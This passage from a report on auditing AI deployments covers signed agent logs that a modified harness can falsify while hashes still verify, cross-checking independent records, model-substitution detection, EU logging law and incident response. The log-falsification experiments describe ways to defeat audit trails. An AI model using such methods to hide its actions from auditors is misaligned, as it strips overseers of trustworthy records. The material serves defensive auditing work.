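Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, or a person may have used the same account.

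Zhao also proves that the problem is unavoidable for anyone who reads only the operator's records. For example, every refund in a month might have passed the refund check, or there might have been one more refund that skipped the check and never entered the log. The log would be identical in both cases, including its hashes and signatures, so no auditor could tell from it which had happened. The IETF's *VAP Framework* (2026) aims for "provably complete" audit trails, but by this argument it would need evidence beyond the operator's own signed entries.

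In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and record each run. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider falsify the log. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain still verified in all 28 runs.

Entries also go missing by accident. When a model sent several tool calls at once, the SWE-agent harness rejected the message and logged neither the calls nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 unmodified runs had incomplete records. In the same study, none of 16 agent frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

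### Comparing the log with other records

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues kept a second record outside the harness's control. A separate program logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the agent started, and every file it changed. The researchers then looked for events that appeared in only one of the two records.

In the cleanest test, the comparison rules were fixed before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, although the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%. It also found genuine gaps in 15 of the unaltered records, all from SWE-agent's rejected messages.

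Whoever runs the second record could falsify it too. The researchers therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the second record exactly.

A record of what the model received cannot reveal that the input was falsified before it arrived. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before sending the result to the model, so the traffic record also showed a pass. The process record still showed the failure, which exposed the change in all 11 cases. Similarly, if someone altered the courier's delivery report before it reached the shop's agent, the provider's copy of the conversation would contain the altered report, and the shop would need the courier's own record to detect the change.

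The shop can use several records that other people already keep:

| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | A refund missing from the log, or a different amount | Whether the refund check ran |
| Host's or relay's bill | Model calls missing from the log | Which model answered, and whether the bill is accurate |
| Network counts | Connections to the host that the application never logged | What the encrypted messages contained |
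| Customer's copy of the chat | An answer that differs from the logged one | Whether the customer edited the copy |
| Model provider's copy of the call | A prompt or answer that a relay changed | Whether the provider used the declared model |

If the log lists 312 refunds in a week and the bank statement lists 313, at least one entry is missing from the log. Equal totals would not prove the log is complete, so the shop should match the refunds one by one, as it does with filter verdicts.

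Comparing records helps only if different parties write them. If a relay's log and bill come from the same database, an entry missing from one will also be missing from the other. An independent record also has to cover every route that requests can take. Counts of network traffic from the shop's office will miss requests from an agent that runs in a cloud data centre.

A reliable record of one refund that did not pass the check disproves the claim that every refund passed, but confirming the claim requires a log that would have shown any such refund. If the refund check's log for one hour is lost, Zhao's method classes the refunds from that hour as undecidable. The shop should report the lost log as a separate fault, but the loss alone does not establish that anyone skipped a check.

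Kühlewind and Birkholz's design also relies on several parties' records, and they acknowledge that it fails if an outside service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

### Evidence without stored conversations

The most useful log for an investigator would contain every prompt and answer, but anyone who stole it could read customers' private messages. Prime Intellect keeps no request logs, but investigators there could still look for signs that the intruder had copied conversations. They recovered every version of the intruder's proxy program, examined the disks and memory of the affected servers, and had records of the processes in the intruder's sessions. They could not determine from this evidence what answers customers had received from the substitute model, so customers had to review whatever outputs they had saved.

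Hashes held by both sides would be a partial remedy. For each request, the host could sign a short receipt containing

H(random number, request, answer)

along with the time and an identifier for the deployment that answered. The host and the customer would each keep the receipt. The customer would also keep the conversation and the random number, and the host would delete both. Without the random number, someone who stole the host's receipts could test guesses such as "Can I have my £40 back?" until a hash matched.

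After the break-in, the host could have listed the receipts from the affected deployment, and each customer could have looked up the matching conversations. Because customers held signed receipts, the intruder could not have changed the list unnoticed. Customers who had saved no conversations would have learned only how many of their requests were affected, and when.

An operator that must be able to reread disputed conversations can store them in encrypted form. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each entry its own key, which their software derives from a key for the whole batch. An auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot read the rest. This protection fails if a court orders the operator to hand over the batch key.

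Customers may also have a right to have their data erased. The software in *aiAuthZ* clears old encrypted messages but keeps their hashes, so the chain can still be verified and each decision stays on record. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme, the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key, because the operator could otherwise use it to derive an entry's key again. They do not claim that this satisfies European privacy law in every case.

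Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that registering even a hash with a public log discloses that an interaction took place at a certain time. They also suggest using a different identifier for each service where possible, because an identifier that follows a request across several services lets those services link a person's activities.

### Legal duties

The main legal duty to keep logs in Europe comes from the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation.

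Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 19, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires providers to keep logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, but only for logs under their control. A deployer whose host keeps no logs may therefore have only its own application's records.

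The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

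Article 12 does not mention hash chains, signatures or outside witnesses. It also does not state who should write the logs or how an auditor should test whether they are complete. An operator could therefore keep the required logs in files that its own administrators can edit.

Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. Zhao reports that in September 2026 the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. US financial firms already have record-keeping duties that can cover AI agents. Rhodes and Kang cite FINRA Rule 4511 and SEC Rule 17a-4, which they associate with the integrity of a firm's books and records.

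## Choosing methods and acting on an alarm

The choice of method depends mostly on whether the model's weights are public and how much the host will cooperate. The overheads in this table come from tests of particular models and prototypes, so they are only a rough guide.

| Situation | Feasible methods | Cooperation needed | Trust placed in | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a closed model | Knowledge questions compared with the developer's own endpoint; border inputs to detect changes; test inputs for filters | None | The developer, which supplies the reference answers | Under $1 per audit |
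| Customer of an open model on an outside host | Text audits and replay with a local copy; attestation | None for text audits; the host must accept a seed for full replay and run a TEE for attestation | Whoever runs the local copy; the chipmaker | Under $0.16 in fees per text audit, plus rented GPUs |
| Host guarding against intruders | Signed weights, checked at loading; replay on an isolated machine; refusal tests; log hashes held elsewhere | Separate teams within the host; an outside witness | The holders of the signing keys | Minutes of hashing per load; GPU time for replays |
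| Agent developer facing doubtful users | An attested wrapper around a public guardrail; signed verdicts | A cloud company that offers TEEs; users who check the proofs | The chipmaker or cloud company; the guardrail's author | About $131 a month extra in one prototype |
| Outside auditor | Hidden test sets; replay or proofs for a random sample; comparison of logs | Access to real traffic, and to the weights or a commitment to them | Whoever supplies the list of requests to sample from | GPU time for replays; 40 to 95 times the original computation for proofs |

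Customers of closed models may get more options. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing private inference, which lets customers check an attestation before they send a prompt.

A host that offers attestation can still have other problems. Miller describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter then disconnected three hosts, apparently including Phala, which runs models only inside TEEs.

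Customers also need to check that a method looks for the changes they care about. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* does not target changes in temperature or reasoning effort, because a relay that bills by the token makes no extra profit from them. A customer whose reference record specifies those settings needs another test for them.

### A plan for a million requests a day

Suppose a company sends a million requests a day to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on an outside host. The average prompt has 1,000 tokens and the average answer 300. The host accepts a seed and runs the model in a TEE. The company rents a machine with four H200 chips for an hour a day to run its own copy of the model. Assume this machine can process 5,000 tokens a second, a figure the company should replace with its own measurement.

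| Check | Volume | Computing time | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal test every hour | 120 extra requests a day | None on the company's machine | Catch weights that no longer refuse |
| Text audit every week | 200 extra requests a week | Part of one rented hour | Catch a cheaper model that answers about 10% of requests |
| Replay of 0.1% of saved answers | 1,000 answers a day | 260 seconds a day | Catch wrong weights, precision or sampling |
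| Attestation at each new connection | 4,800 checks a day | About 8 minutes a day on the host's machines | Catch unapproved software or weights |

The extra requests total 1,040 a week, or 0.015% of the company's traffic. At an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, the rented machine costs $16 a day, or about $5,800 a year, excluding staff time and any extra charge for the TEE.

The company runs the five-request refusal test described earlier every hour and pools the last 100 results once a day. Sending harmful requests could get its account suspended. One relay tested by Wu and colleagues disabled three of their keys after safety refusals, though its reason is unknown. The contract should therefore permit these tests without requiring the company to announce them.

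*API-TAIL* could serve as the weekly audit, but its published results cover much smaller models than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the company would have to calibrate the test for this model. Calibration takes far more work than an audit. For Gemma, the researchers generated two answers to each of 500 prompts in at least 16 configurations, a total of at least 16,000 answers, which would be enough for 80 weekly audits. The company would have to calibrate the test again whenever the model's weights changed.

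Guo and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often replaying one randomly chosen answer can detect a changed model. Their audit recognised more than 40% of answers from a substitute model, but as few as 1.3% of answers from a quantised copy. They estimated the false-alarm rate indirectly, at below 1 in 100,000 answers, because they tested only thousands of requests.

If the company's replay performed equally well, it would have a 98% chance each day of catching a different model that answered 1% of requests. For a quantised copy that answered the same share, the chance would be 12% a day and 98% over 30 days. The company has to confirm these rates on its own set-up. vLLM describes a component for speculative decoding in V4.1 Flash, a speed-up that Karvonen and colleagues did not test.

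The attestation figure assumes that the company keeps 200 connections open and renews each one every hour, which requires 4,800 signed statements a day. Creating a statement took 98 milliseconds in the attested-guardrail prototype described earlier, so 4,800 would take about eight minutes of machine time. Opening a new connection for each of the million daily requests would take 27 hours of machine time a day.

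These four checks do not cover separate filters or tool permissions, so the company still has to send test inputs to those and match their verdicts to its model calls.

### How much one alarm proves

Suppose 2% of 10,000 endpoints deviate from what they declare. An auditor tests all of them with the illustrative 200-request test from the section on testing answers, which had a power of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 1.9%. The auditor then repeats the test on every flagged endpoint:

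| | Number of endpoints | One flag | Two flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviating | 200 | 168 | 141 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 186 | 3.5 |
| Share of flagged endpoints that deviate | | 47% | 98% |

After one flag, the endpoint is still slightly more likely to be honest than not. A second flag is much more informative because few honest endpoints are flagged twice by chance.

The first figure depends heavily on how common deviations are. If 30% of endpoints deviated, which is conceivable for some kinds of reseller, 95% of endpoints with one flag would be deviating. A customer of a well-run host should therefore be slower to believe an alarm than a customer of an unknown relay.

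The second figure holds only if the two results are independent. Some honest endpoints have a permanent quirk, such as an unusual sampling setting, that makes them fail the same test repeatedly. In the *API-TAIL* audits with longer answers, one honest Gemma endpoint failed 6.9% of the time, while the other eight failed at most 0.7%.

If 98 of the 186 false alarms came from endpoints with such quirks, all 98 would fail the second test too, and only 59% of endpoints flagged twice would be deviating. Sending more requests would not help, so the auditor needs a second test that the same quirk is unlikely to affect, such as a replay after a text audit.

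Repeated passes from one account can also be related, because of sticky routing.

### Setting thresholds for continuous monitoring

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one audit can be too high for a weekly test. At 1.9% per test, an honest host has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm in a year.

The company could raise the threshold. If the illustrative test requires more than five atypical answers instead of more than three, the chance of a false alarm over a year drops to about 3%. The test's power against 10% substitution also drops, from 84% to 54% per audit.

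Repeating the audit after each alarm works better. If the company keeps the lower threshold but acts only when a second audit also fails, the yearly chance of a false alarm is about 2% and the power is 71%. If the host is honest, this adds about one audit a year. These figures assume that audit results are independent.

The same approach helps with replay. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, checking 1,000 answers a day would produce three or four false alarms a year. If the company raises an alarm only when two answers fail on the same day, it can expect a false alarm about once every 55 years. It would still have a 91% chance per day of catching a different model that answers 1% of requests. But a software update can make many honest answers fail together, so the company should recalibrate after every declared update.

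The company should write down its rule before it sees the results. Wu and colleagues adjusted their statistics for the number of comparisons they made. They flagged one relay when they adjusted within a small batch, but not when they adjusted across all 35 combinations of relay and model, although both calculations used the same answers.

### Responding to an alarm

How quickly the company should act depends on the alarm. If the model's true refusal rate is 98%, a failed hourly refusal test is almost never a false alarm, so the company should save the evidence and stop sensitive work within minutes. After a single flag from the weekly audit, it can usually repeat the test first.

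CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making forensic copies, including of the model's weights, before containing an incident. A host that restores the correct model first may destroy its only copy of the substitute. A customer cannot copy the host's disks, but it can save its own prompts, settings, answers, token counts and attestation reports, and ask the host in writing to keep its logs. CoSAI stresses saving the raw answers because the same prompt may not produce them again. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns that evidence can disappear if an organisation has not planned ahead.

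**Auditors should repeat the test against a fresh reference.** Wu and colleagues saw some flags change on retesting, and they advise users to repeat the comparison under the same conditions before changing anything. The trusted answers must also be new, because an old reference can create a small gap by itself. Across different collections, the official GPT-6 Astra API scored between 95.2% and 99.2% on the same questions. If the reference comes through a relay, the auditor should fix the provider and turn off fallback routing, as Fang and colleagues did.

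**Rule out innocent causes.** The company can check most of them from its own records and public notices:

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| Announced update | The developer's change log and the release named in the reference record |
| Disclosed fallback | The model name in each response, the contract and the price charged |
| Added instructions | The number of input tokens reported for an identical request |
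| New filter or stricter refusals | Whether the difference remains when refusals are left out |
| Fault on some servers | Results by account, region and time of day |
| Fault in the test | Whether the trusted endpoint passes when compared with itself |

A host that rebuilds its server from vLLM's instructions for V4.1 Flash may replace the September weights by accident, because the instructions now load the October weights by default. If the reference record names the September release, this is still a deviation, but the remedy is to correct the setting.

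Refusals can also look like a drop in ability. One relay in the study by Wu and colleagues refused harmless questions in 29 of 135 answers, while the official API refused once. The accuracy gap between them disappeared when the researchers excluded refusals. An added filter or instruction would explain this at least as well as a weaker model would.

If the difference remains after a text audit, the company can move to a stronger method. It can replay the saved answers with the declared weights or, for a closed model, ask the developer whether the requests arrived and which model answered them. If it buys through a relay, it can send the same requests directly to the host to find out whether the relay or the host is responsible.

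After an alarm, the shop can switch to a backup host or stop sensitive work. For example, it could let its agent keep answering questions but send every refund to a person. CoSAI's sample plan makes an engineer responsible for taking a model offline and an incident commander accountable for the decision, after consulting the legal team. The shop should agree on these roles in advance and keep a backup host that has passed the same tests and does not get its answers from the same supplier. CoSAI recommends returning to normal in stages, with closer monitoring.

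**Notifying the people affected.** A useful notice gives the start and end times, the affected endpoint, how its behaviour changed and what remains unknown. CoSAI lists several laws with strict reporting deadlines, including the EU's rules on personal-data breaches and on financial institutions, and advises companies to consult lawyers. A relay that sent prompts to an undisclosed host may have exposed personal data, although not every model swap does.

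**Reviewing past outputs.** The review should go back to the last time a reliable check passed. If the company relies only on a weekly audit, that could be seven million answers. The hourly refusal test narrows the period to about an hour if the substitute handles all the traffic and does not refuse the test prompts. If a partial substitution went unnoticed for 53 hours, as long as the substitution at Prime Intellect lasted, the company would have 2.2 million answers to review.

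Rerunning all those prompts on the rented machine would take at least five days of continuous processing. The company should first check actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. It can then use a safety classifier to find requests that the declared model would probably have refused, and have people review those. CoSAI recommends reviewing the incident itself within one to two weeks of resolving it.

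### Contracts and consumer law

A customer has a stronger claim if the contract includes the reference record. The contract should also require notice of changes, permit audits, set a minimum period for keeping logs, and apply the same duties to any supplier behind a relay.

The contract should set compensation in advance, because the price difference between the models can be small. Suppose a host sold DeepSeek V4 Pro but answered 10% of a customer's million daily requests with V4.1 Flash. At September 2026 output prices and 300 tokens per answer, the customer would overpay by about $83 a day. That could be much less than the cost of the investigation, let alone the harm from a wrong answer.

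The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, has drafted terms that private customers could adapt. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to report certain changes to their AI systems or service providers and let the government suspend a system for "performance issues", according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*.

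In June 2026 GSA requested comments on a revised draft contract clause about protecting data in large language models. PubKGroup reports that the draft requires notice of incidents within 72 hours and extends relevant duties to subcontractors, including the model's developer and operator. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government would have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. Because the draft focuses on data, a customer who borrows from it should state that an undeclared change of model counts as an incident.

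Consumer law may help people who bought a subscription because of its advertising. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accused of Misleading Users Over Soaring AI Costs in New Lawsuit* describes a lawsuit by Karl Kahn, who alleges that the usage limits on Claude Max plans were much lower than advertised. Florida has sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive practices law and wants a court to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. The privacy group EPIC cites that case in arguing that existing consumer law applies to AI.

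Both cases involve accusations that a company misdescribed its service, but neither concerns a substituted model. A customer bringing such a claim over a model would need more than one statistical flag. In the example where 2% of endpoints deviate, an endpoint flagged once has a 47% probability of deviating, just short of the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts in England and the United States generally use. The customer would also have to show that the company had promised the model, version or precision in question.
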